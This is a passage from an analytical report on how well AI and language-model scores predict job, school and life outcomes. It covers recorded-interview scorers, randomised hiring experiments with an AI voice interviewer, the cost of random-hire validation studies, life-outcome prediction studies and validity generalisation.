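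The model avoids ties because it uses a regression, which produces finely graded numbers. A prompted model that picks from a few categories can bunch its ratings as badly as a recruiter, as happened in the audit of nine models on interview answers.

### What finding a new job shows

The evidence that the model predicts who gets a new job is much stronger than the evidence that it does so better than the recruiters. In the regression with both scores, the difference between their coefficients for a new job was 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.3 and a 95% interval from about −1 to 12. This difference was significant only at the 10% level, as was the difference for unemployed people who found work. Only the difference for seniority was significant at the 5% level.

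Seniority is the weakest of the three outcomes. It comes from the person's latest job title, so someone who was already a senior programmer when they applied and never moved counts as a success. Experienced people may also have better stories to tell in an interview. When the researchers controlled for education, years of experience, employment status and the job applied for, the model's results for a new job and for finding work hardly changed, but its coefficient for seniority fell from 6.1 points per standard deviation to about 3.6 and was significant only at the 10% level.

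Avery and colleagues say they pre-registered the new-job and employment outcomes but not seniority. They also pre-registered promotion but dropped it because fewer than 2% of candidates had been promoted. The trial's public registration, Avery (2024), *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment*, lists only outcomes such as dropping out and evaluation scores. According to it, the study of employers' evaluations will be registered separately. Part of the record is not public, so outsiders can't use it to check the plan for the LinkedIn outcomes.

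A new job is also an ambiguous sign of quality. About 30% of the candidates had full-time jobs when they applied. Counting new jobs treats one who moved to a worse job as a success and one who turned down a mediocre offer as a failure. Pay records would help distinguish these cases, but they wouldn't show how well anyone worked.

Other employers decided who got a new job, and they probably held interviews too. Someone who tells a clear story about overcoming a setback may impress both the model and the next hiring manager without being a better programmer. The study therefore shows that the model can predict success in the job market, which depends partly on interviewing well.

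Some of those employers may have used the same scorer. The registration names the platform as HireVue, which Avery and colleagues report was used by more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies at the time. Suppose that for one applicant in ten, getting a new job depended only on whether they scored above the median on this scorer at another company. That alone would create a correlation of about .08 between the model's scores and getting a new job, but only about .03 for the recruiters' scores. The true share is unknown, but researchers could estimate the problem by asking applicants which other companies had given them a recorded interview, then repeating the analysis without those who had taken one.

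Using LinkedIn adds errors because some people don't update their profiles. If these errors are unrelated to applicants' scores, they weaken the correlations. For example, if a fifth of the people who found a new job hadn't recorded it, the true correlations would be about .18 for the model and .10 for the recruiters. Applicants with and without a matched profile had almost identical average scores, though Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants were somewhat less likely to have one.

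The researchers also repeated the analysis using only people who had reacted to a LinkedIn post in the past year, and the model still predicted a new job. The gap between the model and the recruiters was again significant only at the 10% level. They ran the same check for unemployed people who found work, but the result is hard to interpret because it covers 401 people, more than the 292 in the original analysis.

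Avery and colleagues argue that out-of-date profiles could bias the comparison only if scores were related to how often people update their profiles, which the researchers think is unlikely. But the interview was meant to measure communication and drive, and people with more of both may well keep their profiles more current. Records that don't depend on the applicant, such as tax or payroll data, would remove this doubt.

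The last weakness is that only 40% of the people invited to record an interview completed it, compared with 68% for a live Zoom interview and 85% for a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest. People who dropped out have no interview score, so the study can't show whether the model would have predicted their careers.

Applicants who completed the interview look similar to the full pool in résumé scores and education. The completion rate was 40% both overall and among applicants in the top quarter of résumé scores, and 41% among those with a degree. The résumé tool also predicted who would get a new job about as well among all applicants (4.3 points per standard deviation) as among those who completed the interview (5.4 points). Completion was 5 percentage points lower among women than among men.

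For an employer that already uses recorded interviews, the applicants who complete them are the right group to study, because only they will get a score. An employer considering recorded interviews should also count the applicants it would lose. If it now confirms applicants' interest by email, a recorded interview would cut the pool by about half, and strong candidates would drop out at about the same rate as weak ones.

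## Randomised hiring experiments

Following up applicants can show that a score predicts their outcomes, but not that an employer who uses the score gets better staff. Recruiters might ignore the score, or it might add nothing to what they already know. To test whether using the score helps, an employer can randomly assign applicants to two hiring processes, one with the score and one without, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has recorded, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the process.

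Randomising also avoids the problem that rejected applicants have no job outcomes. Researchers can measure whether each applicant was hired and still employed after a month, and for rejected applicants the answer is no.

The result describes the whole process, though, not just the score, and a process can improve even if the score is worthless. For example, a 40-minute software interview may put off people who don't much want the job, but any other 40-minute task might do the same.

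A hiring experiment measures a score's validity directly only if the score alone decides who is hired. If an employer hires the top 20% of applicants on a score with validity r, the average hire performs 1.40r standard deviations above the average applicant. If the employer uses a different score for each of two groups of applicants, and one group's hires perform .14 standard deviations better, the scores' validities differ by .10. In the experiments below, people made the hiring decisions, so this calculation doesn't apply.

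### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The 67,056 eligible applications were randomly assigned to an AI voice agent (40,103), a human recruiter (13,557) or a choice between the two (13,396).

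The voice agent used a language model to hold a spoken conversation. It followed the recruiters' interview guide, which covers up to 14 topics, and told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, rated the interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to make an offer.

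The experiment tests whether recruiters can decide as well from interviews by an AI as from interviews by a person. The language model asked the questions but did not rate candidates, so there is no model score to validate.

| Group | Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| All applicants | Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
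| All applicants | Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Accepted an offer | Started the job | 68.75% | 73.14% |
| Accepted an offer | Still employed after a month | 56.52% | 60.07% |
| Started the job | Still employed after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% |

Among all applicants, the AI interviews increased offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. All three differences are well beyond what chance would explain. The revised version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports 12% more offers, more job starts and higher retention, with no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

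The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts. Of the people who started, 626 of 763 in the human group and 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group stayed for a month, which is 82% in both groups. The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to stay for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% gain in retention among people who started the job, but in the paper that gain is among people who accepted an offer, more than a quarter of whom never started.

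For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews produced about ten extra starters, about eight of whom lasted a month, the same rate as other starters. The extra hires might have done worse if recruiters had simply lowered their standards. Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI interviews gave recruiters more relevant information. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average and the recruiters 5.5, even though 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI and 7% because of technical failures.

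More generous recruiters would also explain the result if their judgments had little to do with who stays, because even extra offers made at random would then add hires who stay as long as the rest. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and rated them higher, at an average of 2.01 against 1.90, entirely because they gave more 2s and fewer 1s. When deciding on applicants the AI had interviewed, they also gave less weight to the interview rating and more to the language test.

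Comparing results per offer removes the effect of making more offers. In the human group 53.1% of offers led to someone who was still employed after a month, and in the AI group 55.6% did. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 5.8 points, so it is unclear whether the AI interviews helped recruiters choose better people.

Another possible explanation is speed. In *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast discussion of the study, Benzell and Fradkin point out that an AI can interview someone immediately, while a recruiter has to find a time. Call-centre applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so a quick interview may reach them before they lose interest or take another job. But applicants interviewed by AI then waited longer for a decision, because the recruiters took longer to review AI interviews than their own. Which explanation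 is right matters to anyone who wants to use the study as evidence that AI interviews measure applicants better, but not to an employer who only wants more staff.

The productivity result is weaker than the others. Zhao and Wei note that only some hires had performance records and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two groups performed equally well. One month is also a short time. According to Benzell and Fradkin, only about 2% of the applicants in the human group were still employed 120 days after being hired.

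In the group offered a choice, 78% of those who chose picked the AI. They scored lower on tests than people who picked a human, with 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills. An employer that let applicants choose and then compared the two kinds of interview would therefore be comparing different kinds of people. The choice is also information about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which employers that take the choice into account hire better people but weaker applicants are worse off.

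PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### An AI interview before a blind final round

In Aka and colleagues' two experiments on the micro1 platform, a language model graded the applicants. A hiring manager who hadn't seen the grades then interviewed the finalists and passed or failed them.

One experiment tested the value of the AI report alone. The researchers advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed the software interview. They then randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report and the résumé or to one who saw only the résumé and its keyword score. The hiring manager passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5 points with a standard error of 8.5. Everyone had completed the interview before the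 assignment, so differences in motivation can't explain the gap.

The other experiment tested the whole process on the 34,493 people who applied for the junior web engineering job. The researchers assigned 25,536 of them to a process that began with the software interview and 8,957 to ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 of the finalists from the AI process (54%) and 12 of the others (34%).

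That 20-point gain has a standard error of 11.8, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 43 points. When the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the group labels among the finalists, they got a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for résumé scores and other characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points and made it statistically significant. The AI group also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from. In one simulation by the researchers, this difference alone created a gap of 4.5 points, but a second simulation based on actual résumé scores found no gap.

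The manager didn't know how each finalist had been chosen, so the AI's grades could not influence the manager's decision. This rules out the most obvious kind of criterion contamination. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that the AI report helps recruiters find people who do well in a technical interview, but they can't show how those people would do in the job.

If the manager's opinions of the finalists are normally distributed, a rise in the pass rate from 29% to 46% corresponds to a shift of about .45 standard deviations in those opinions. Structured interviews correlate .42 with job performance on average, by the revised estimate. If the manager's opinions do too, and the report improves performance only through qualities the manager notices, then the finalists chosen with the report would perform roughly .19 standard deviations better. If the correlation were instead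 .19, the average for unstructured interviews, the gain would be about .09 standard deviations.

The experiment with four jobs also provides some evidence on the grades themselves. About 54% of the finalists whom the model had rated at least Mid-level on all three technical skills passed, whether or not the recruiter had seen the report, compared with 36% of all 140 finalists. The grades therefore predicted the manager's decisions even where nobody in the process had used them. But the sample is small, and recruiters had already selected the finalists on their résumés.

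The evidence from later employment is harder to interpret. In the 2025 version of the paper, 23% of the applicants followed up from the AI process had a new job on LinkedIn after five months, against 18% from the ordinary process, a difference of 5.9 points before rounding (standard error 2.6). The current version gives separate rates within the AI group of 23% for people who passed the AI interview, 21% for those who failed it and 16% for those who never completed it. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from who was willing to complete the interview, rather than how well they did.

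The 23% also includes the finalists, 41% of whom had a new job, and some of them may have been hired for the advertised job. If the LinkedIn sample included all 287 people who passed, 35 of them finalists, the rate among the non-finalists was about 20%, no higher than among those who failed. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest relationship between passing and having a new job.

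Experiments on a hiring process can also measure how much time it takes, which a validity coefficient leaves out. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours on interviews. Applicants therefore spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

### Testing the scores directly

Schonemann and Heene proposed random admissions, and the same approach would directly test a model's judgments in hiring. The model would score every applicant, and the employer would hire a random sample of those who meet the basic legal and safety requirements, regardless of score. Unlike cut-off and leniency comparisons, this covers more than borderline applicants.

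The employer should hide the scores from managers and not tell them which employees came from the random sample, because managers might treat those employees differently or expect less of them. The model and prompt should stay the same throughout the experiment.

Before the first hire, the researchers should write down the outcome, when they will measure it, how they will treat people who leave early and which statistical test they will use. Otherwise, they could measure retention, ratings and sales and then report whichever correlated best with the scores. Registering the plan publicly lets others check whether they followed it. For *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel registered their experiment and an analysis plan the day before the first applications, but they uploaded a corrected plan 18 days after applications began.

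The number of random hires needed depends on the true correlation between the model's scores and the outcome. The models in the Amazon study and in Avery and colleagues' study had correlations of .12 and .14 with their outcomes, so .15 is a reasonable target. An employer needs about 347 random hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

The main cost is the weaker average performance of random hires. The table assumes that the employer would otherwise hire the top 20% on the score. It also assumes that a one-standard-deviation difference in performance is worth 40% of pay, or $16,000 a year for a job paying $40,000. The 40% figure is a common rule of thumb in personnel psychology.

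| True correlation | Random hires needed | Average loss per hire, in standard deviations | Total loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 783 | .14 | $1.75 million |
| .15 | 347 | .21 | $1.17 million |
| .20 | 194 | .28 | $0.87 million |
| .30 | 85 | .42 | $0.57 million |

A weaker score costs more to test. If the correlation is half as large, each random hire costs the employer half as much, but the experiment needs about four times as many, so the total cost roughly doubles. If the score is worthless, random hiring costs nothing compared with hiring on the score. The table overstates the cost for an employer whose current hiring method is less accurate than the score.

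These numbers assume that .15 is the correlation with the outcome as the employer measures it. If it is instead the correlation with error-free performance, and the outcome is one supervisor's rating with a reliability of .52, the employer can expect a correlation of only .11 and needs about 669 hires. Averaging two supervisors' ratings reduces that to about 511, and collecting the second ratings is much cheaper than hiring another 158 people at random. A yes/no outcome also requires more hires. If 82% of hires stay for a month, as in the call-centre experiment, and the score correlates .15 with an underlying, normally distributed tendency to stay, the employer needs about 745 hires.

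An employer that hires 50 people a year would need about seven years to reach 347 hires, even if it hired everyone at random. Large recruitment firms and vendors that pool their clients' data could reach that number much faster. PSG matched 4,160 of the applications in its three-month experiment to employee records, so 347 random hires would have been about 8% of that number.

The employer can reduce the total loss from 73 standard deviations of yearly performance to about 34 by hiring random people from only the top and bottom fifths of the scores. The wider spread of scores makes their relationship with performance easier to detect, so the experiment needs only about 162 people, half of whom would have been hired anyway. The researchers would have to correct the correlation for the exaggerated spread, and they couldn't tell whether the score distinguishes between people in the middle.

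Advancing a random sample of applicants only as far as a blind interview is much cheaper. If each interview took an hour, 347 of them would cost about $19,000 at the $55 an hour that Aka and colleagues use for recruiters' time. This would be a good first test, because a model that can't predict the result of a technical interview probably can't predict technical work either. But passing would show only that the model can predict interviews.

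Showing that a model predicts better than recruiters takes many more people than showing that it predicts at all. If the true correlations are those Avery and colleagues found (.14 for the model, .08 for the recruiters and .43 between the two), a study needs outcomes for about 2,500 people, roughly three times as many as theirs had, for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. An employer deciding whether to replace its recruiters' scores would therefore usually do better to randomise which method it uses and compare their costs and results than to wait for proof that one score is more valid.

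## Predicting school and life outcomes

A score can't predict an outcome better than the evidence behind it allows. For example, a model that reads a one-page résumé can't know that the applicant's new manager will resign a month later. Hiring studies don't show where this limit lies, because most are small and many have outcomes only for the people hired. Studies in sociology and education have larger samples, follow people for years and include outcomes for people an employer would have rejected.

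### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, hundreds of researchers competed to predict outcomes for American teenagers and their families. The data came from what is now called the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, a survey of children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000 that deliberately included many births to unmarried mothers. Contestants had 12,942 variables about the families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also had six outcomes at age 15 for 2,121 of the 4,242 families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

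The 160 teams that took part used many different methods. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The best R² was .23 for material hardship, .19 for school grades and .03 for layoffs, where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone.

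These figures imply correlations of at least .48, .44 and .17. Sociologists regard an R² of .19 as poor, yet a correlation of .44 would top the revised list of average correlations for hiring methods. At .44, a child predicted to be in the top half for grades has about a 64% chance of being there, if predicted and actual grades are normally distributed. Both views are reasonable, because predictions this accurate are useful for choosing among many people but unreliable for a decision about one child.

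### Nearly 500 outcomes

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best one using one group of families and measured its accuracy on another.

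The median R² was .03, which corresponds to a correlation of about .17. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly or follow a known course, such as whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (.63), the child's height (.62) and household income (.53).

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R² was .01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was .35, the median gain was .06. The gain was much larger for height, where the winner's R² was .62 and the benchmark, which used only the child's sex, reached .33. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine raised the benchmark's R² to .62, which eliminated the gain.

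Outcomes measured with scales that combine several questions had a median R² of .06, compared with .02 for other outcomes, probably because errors in the separate answers partly cancel out. Outcomes about parents alone were more predictable (.11) than outcomes about the teenager alone (.02).

These results come from one survey, with predictions six years ahead. The researchers have so far used only half the families and are keeping the other half to check the results after peer review. They didn't test language models.

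### Language models and life histories

A language model might do better because it has already learned, for example, that an apprenticeship usually leads to a vocational certificate. A model trained only on a survey has to learn this from the survey data. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on about 65,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for decades. They wrote each person's life as a dated list of events, such as finishing school, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They trained Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, on 18 tasks using these histories.

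In the main task, the model received the events of a person's life up to a random point and predicted the next event and the person's age when it happened.

| Model | Correct event | Correct event and age | Average error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

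LifeSentence was only 3.4 percentage points better than XGBoost at predicting what would happen next, but it was much better at predicting when. When it got the event right, it also got the exact age right 57% of the time, against 26% for XGBoost. Across all predictions, LifeSentence got both right 35.3% of the time and XGBoost 15.0%. The abstract describes this as a threefold improvement on the best baseline, but 35.3% is about 2.4 times 15.0%.

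Predicting the next event is also a different task from ranking people. Military service is almost always followed by the end of military service, so a model can predict that event correctly for almost every recruit without any information about how recruits differ. The mortality result is similarly limited. LifeSentence correctly predicted death as the next event 29.8% of the time, against 10.3% for XGBoost, but a model can raise that figure by predicting death more often. The accuracy figures don't show how well the model distinguishes between people of the same age and occupation, which an employer would need to know.

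A language model added little to a conventional model in a competition to predict births. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that turned population register records into written "books of life" and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The books included a prediction from a conventional decision-tree model, and the team attributed most of the language model's accuracy to that prediction. A version trained without the prediction did worse in the team's own tests. This doesn't rule out the approach of Liu, Xi and colleagues, who used different outcomes and models, but it is a reason to report how much a language model adds to a conventional one.

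### Prompted models and life satisfaction

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict people's life satisfaction without being trained for the task. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. They gave the models a description of each person's income, health, education, country and other characteristics, and asked how satisfied the person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary regression to 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

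The regression was wrong by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B and 1.80 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku also did worse than the regression. All the methods made their largest errors on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, the people a welfare agency would most want to find. This happened even with the regression, because any method that explains only part of the differences between people makes predictions close to the average. The pattern was stronger in the language models.

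The models identified which facts mattered but weighted them incorrectly, overestimating the harm of unemployment and poor health and underestimating the benefits of income and a sense of freedom. After the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics, actual satisfaction across countries ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. Telling Claude that average satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa reduced its errors there but also changed its predictions for Latin America.

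This comparison may make the prompted models look worse at ranking people than they are. The regression was fitted to data from about 51,000 people that showed how satisfaction is distributed, while the models had to estimate it. Average error also penalizes a model for rating everyone too high, even if it ranks them correctly. Dawes found that formulas with random weights predicted about as well as judges, which suggests that wrong weights alone need not ruin a ranking. Correlations within each country would have shown whether the models rank people better than this comparison implies. All four models are now old. The study also tests inference rather than forecasting, because people reported their circumstances and their satisfaction in the same survey.

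### Childhood essays

People's own writing may contain information that the fixed categories of a survey miss. In 1969, 11-year-olds in the National Child Development Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of 1958, wrote a short essay imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, tested how well these essays predicted the writers' level of education at age 33.

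An OpenAI model converted each essay, typically about 250 words, into 1,536 numbers. Wolfram added measures of vocabulary, readability and errors, and fitted a combination of statistical models to predict the outcomes. This trained scorer therefore learned from people's outcomes rather than raters' opinions. Wolfram fitted the same kind of model with 22 variables from the children's teachers, such as ratings of general knowledge and behaviour, and with genetic scores from blood samples. The table gives the models' accuracy for people outside the training data.

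| Information | R² for education at 33 | Correlation (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' education | .12 | .35 |
| Seven facts about the child and family | .18 | .42 |
| Genetic scores | .19 | .44 |
| Essay | .26 | .51 |
| Teachers' ratings | .29 | .54 |
| Essay and teachers' ratings | .36 | .60 |
| Essay, teachers' ratings and genetic scores | .38 | .62 |

One short essay predicted education almost as well as a formula fitted to ratings from teachers who knew the child. The teachers made no forecasts themselves, and the formula probably predicts better than they would have. Adding the essay to the ratings raised R² by .07, so the essay contained information the ratings did not capture.

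The essays mostly reflected ability, predicting a general measure of cognitive ability at age 11 with an R² of .57 but children's scholastic motivation with an R² of only .08. Ability strongly affects how long someone stays in education, so education is an unusually easy outcome to predict with this method.

The same essays were much less useful for predicting mental health. In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 7,226 of the writers would report many depressive symptoms at age 23, and 6.9% did. A regression on sex, father's social class, parents' psychiatric history, cognitive ability and two teacher ratings of behaviour had an AUC of .737. The best of seven trained language models, given only the essays, had an AUC of .670. Four prompted models rated the well-being expressed in the essays, and regressions on their ratings had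 AUCs of .54 to .57, barely better than chance.

Predictions from the six facts correlated with the outcome at roughly .22, those from the best trained model at .16 and those from the prompted models at about .05. Adding any of the text scores to the six facts raised the AUC by at most .005, too little to distinguish from chance. The trained models had largely learned to recognise sex and ability from the essays, and the regression on the six facts already included both. The models were small, and a stronger one might find more. But employers can still learn from the two studies that writing which predicts one outcome well may add nothing to predictions of another.

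### Admission essays and graduation

In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) compared a model directly with human judges. They studied 309,594 people who applied to US universities in 2008–09 and wrote up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, such as leadership or perseverance. The researchers trained RoBERTa, the older language model used in the interview scorer that Avery and colleagues tested, to reproduce these judgments. They used national records to see who had graduated within six years (78% had), so the outcome didn't depend on one university's admissions decisions.

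| Whose judgments | AUC of the human ratings | AUC of the model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | .565 | .574 |
| Admissions officers | .587 | .603 |

The model did better in both comparisons, but neither difference is statistically significant. In the remaining 306,463 applications, the models had AUCs of .560 and .576. An AUC of .576 corresponds to a correlation of about .11, close to the coefficients for interview scores in hiring.

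The admissions officers agreed with each other less than the research assistants did. Krippendorff's alpha for the seven qualities ranged from .15 to .60 among the officers, compared with .57 to .83 among the assistants. Even so, the model trained on the officers' judgments predicted graduation slightly better than the one trained on the assistants' judgments. The officers may have noticed something relevant that the assistants' stricter coding rules left out.

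The essay scores added little to what universities already knew. In an analysis that accounted for test scores, background and activities, a test score one standard deviation above average was associated with an increase in the chance of graduating from 78% to about 84%. The seven qualities combined were associated with an increase to about 81%, if the qualities are unrelated to one another.

Lira and colleagues also trained a model directly on graduation rather than on the seven qualities. Its AUC was .626, against .568 for the qualities under the same procedure. The model therefore picked up something that the human judges had not marked, but it may not be a quality that a university wants to reward. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, found that the essays in 60,000 applications to the University of California reflected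 family income and test scores, both of which could help a model predict graduation. The scores for the seven qualities, by contrast, were almost unrelated to applicants' background.

All these people wrote their essays before AI could do it for them, and the applicants didn't know that a model would score them. Lira and colleagues warn that applicants would adapt their essays to an algorithm that counted towards admission. Their model also scored a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter extremely high for helping others, so the right vocabulary could fool it.

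### Unpredictable lives or thin data

There are two explanations for low accuracy. Chance and later events may decide so much that no information available beforehand would help, or the researchers may have too few people or the wrong facts about them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, give a formula that makes the question more precise:

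expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The error in predicting a person's outcome from everything recorded about them has two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

Suppose a large group of children have identical records, and their grades average 2.8 with a standard deviation of .6. An algorithm that predicts 3.0 for all of them has an average squared error of .36 + .04, or .40. A better algorithm could remove the .04. Only new information that distinguishes between the children could reduce the .36, so that error is "irreducible" only with these records.

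To find out where the prediction errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey, choosing many whose children's grades were far from the best algorithm's predictions. Some children's lives had changed after the last survey the algorithm could use. The father of a girl they call Bella died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because he had spent that term attending online school from the basement and playing video games. His grades then recovered.

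In other cases, the information existed but the survey had missed it. Lola did better than predicted, with help from her grandparents and a neighbour who got her ready for school. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. On the survey, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available and didn't convey that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

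People can usually find a reason for an outcome they already know about, so these stories don't prove what caused the grades. The interviewers did not know the predicted or actual grades, which protects against leading questions but not against the families' hindsight. It is more informative that the researchers found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

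Even if researchers asked people about everything, they couldn't learn the average outcome for each combination of answers. Just 33 yes/no questions have 8.6 billion possible combinations, more than the number of people alive. Researchers have to assume that the facts combine in some simple way, which helps explain why models with a few variables do about as well as complicated ones.

Language models may reduce learning error through their general knowledge, as Liu, Xi and colleagues hoped. They can also lower irreducible error by turning essays or interviews into additional usable data, although neither approach would have predicted the death of Bella's father.

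The studies of essays and births support the view that the data are too thin, at least for some outcomes. In the British data, the essay and teachers' ratings together predicted education with an R² of .36, twice the .18 of a separate model based on family background. That .18 was close to the Challenge's best result for grades, so the British children weren't simply easier to predict. But the Challenge data already included test scores and a teacher survey, and years of education are a steadier outcome than one term's grades. For births, a small survey predicted better than records of a whole population, largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children.

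An employer shouldn't treat the Challenge's .19 as a limit on predicting job performance. A 12-month forecast leaves less time for unexpected events than a six-year one, and a work sample is more relevant to a job than a childhood survey is. On the other hand, job applicants are more alike than the children in the survey, which makes differences in their performance harder to predict.

### Which conclusion the results support

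*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses the Challenge to show how to argue from a model's accuracy to a wider claim. In its method, which comes from psychological testing, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions that would make it valid, check the evidence for each condition and narrow the conclusion where the evidence falls short.

The Challenge measured accuracy well, because contestants could not see the outcomes the organisers used to judge them. It is somewhat uncertain who won, since repeating the evaluation on resampled families changed the winner for grades more than half the time. This hardly affects the conclusion, because every team did poorly.

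The low accuracy shows that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the teams' methods were varied enough, and the sample large enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. The low accuracy must also not be due to missing facts or a badly chosen outcome measure. The 160 teams used varied methods, but 4,242 families is a small sample for 12,942 variables, and interviews revealed facts missing from the data. Accuracy in other research also differs by outcome. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties that predicted hourly wages with an R² of .53 but predicted total income and employment poorly.

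They therefore accept only the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be inaccurate, especially for young and disadvantaged people. The study of 484 outcomes strengthens the case that the problem goes beyond the Challenge's six. It can't show that the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because it used the same families, with even fewer of them in the training data.

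The same reasoning applies to a vendor whose interview scores correlate .14 with later employment. The vendor can blame the low figure on the unpredictability of careers only if it shows that better questions, longer interviews or other evidence would not have helped. A higher correlation would not be enough to justify using a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that justification as a separate inference, which requires evidence that the decision rule serves its purpose, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects. An essay score that predicts graduation by detecting family income could be accurate without meeting these requirements.

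## Whether a result holds for other jobs, groups and model versions

Few employers can run their own validity study. Most rely on one that a vendor ran on other people, in another job and often with an earlier version of the tool.

### Borrowing evidence from another employer

Until the 1970s, most psychologists thought employers had to validate a test again at every workplace, because studies of the same test in similar jobs kept giving different results. In 1977 Schmidt and Hunter argued that most of these differences came from small samples, and much of the rest from differences in range restriction and in the reliability of the outcome measures. If the true correlation is .20 at each of 20 employers and each tests 80 people, only about nine will get a significant result, although the test works equally well at all of them.

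Psychologists call this argument validity generalisation, and the evidence supports a moderate version of it. In the studies from this century, the corrected validity of ability tests lies between .08 and .36 in about 80% of settings. An employer can therefore expect an ability test to predict performance to some extent in almost any setting, but how well it predicts will vary.

An employer with a small study of its own can combine it with the earlier research:

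estimate = (r/SE² + m/SD²) / (1/SE² + 1/SD²)

Here r is the employer's own correlation, SE is its standard error, m is the average correlation in earlier research, and SD is the spread between employers after removing chance. For ability tests, m is .16 and SD is about .08, both before corrections. If the employer tests 80 people and finds r = .30 with SE = .11, the combined estimate is .21. The employer would need to test about 150 people for its own result to count as much as the earlier research.

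Nobody has a trustworthy m or SD for language models, because the few studies that compare interview or simulation scores with later or current outcomes used different models, questions and outcomes. A language model is also a method that can measure different qualities, such as teamwork with one prompt and coding skill with another, so "AI interviews are valid" is about as vague as "questionnaires are valid". In Sood's test, the accuracy of one model and prompt varied widely between vacancies, though some of that spread is chance because each vacancy had about 26 candidates.

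Borrowing a validation result from another setting is reasonable when the model, prompt and questions are the same, the jobs involve the same work and the applicants are similar. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, have similar requirements. Job analyses must show that people in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours, and the original research must include a study of fairness to the relevant groups. Under the Guidelines, promotional literature and testimonials are not substitutes for evidence of validity.

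### Whether a score predicts equally well for different groups

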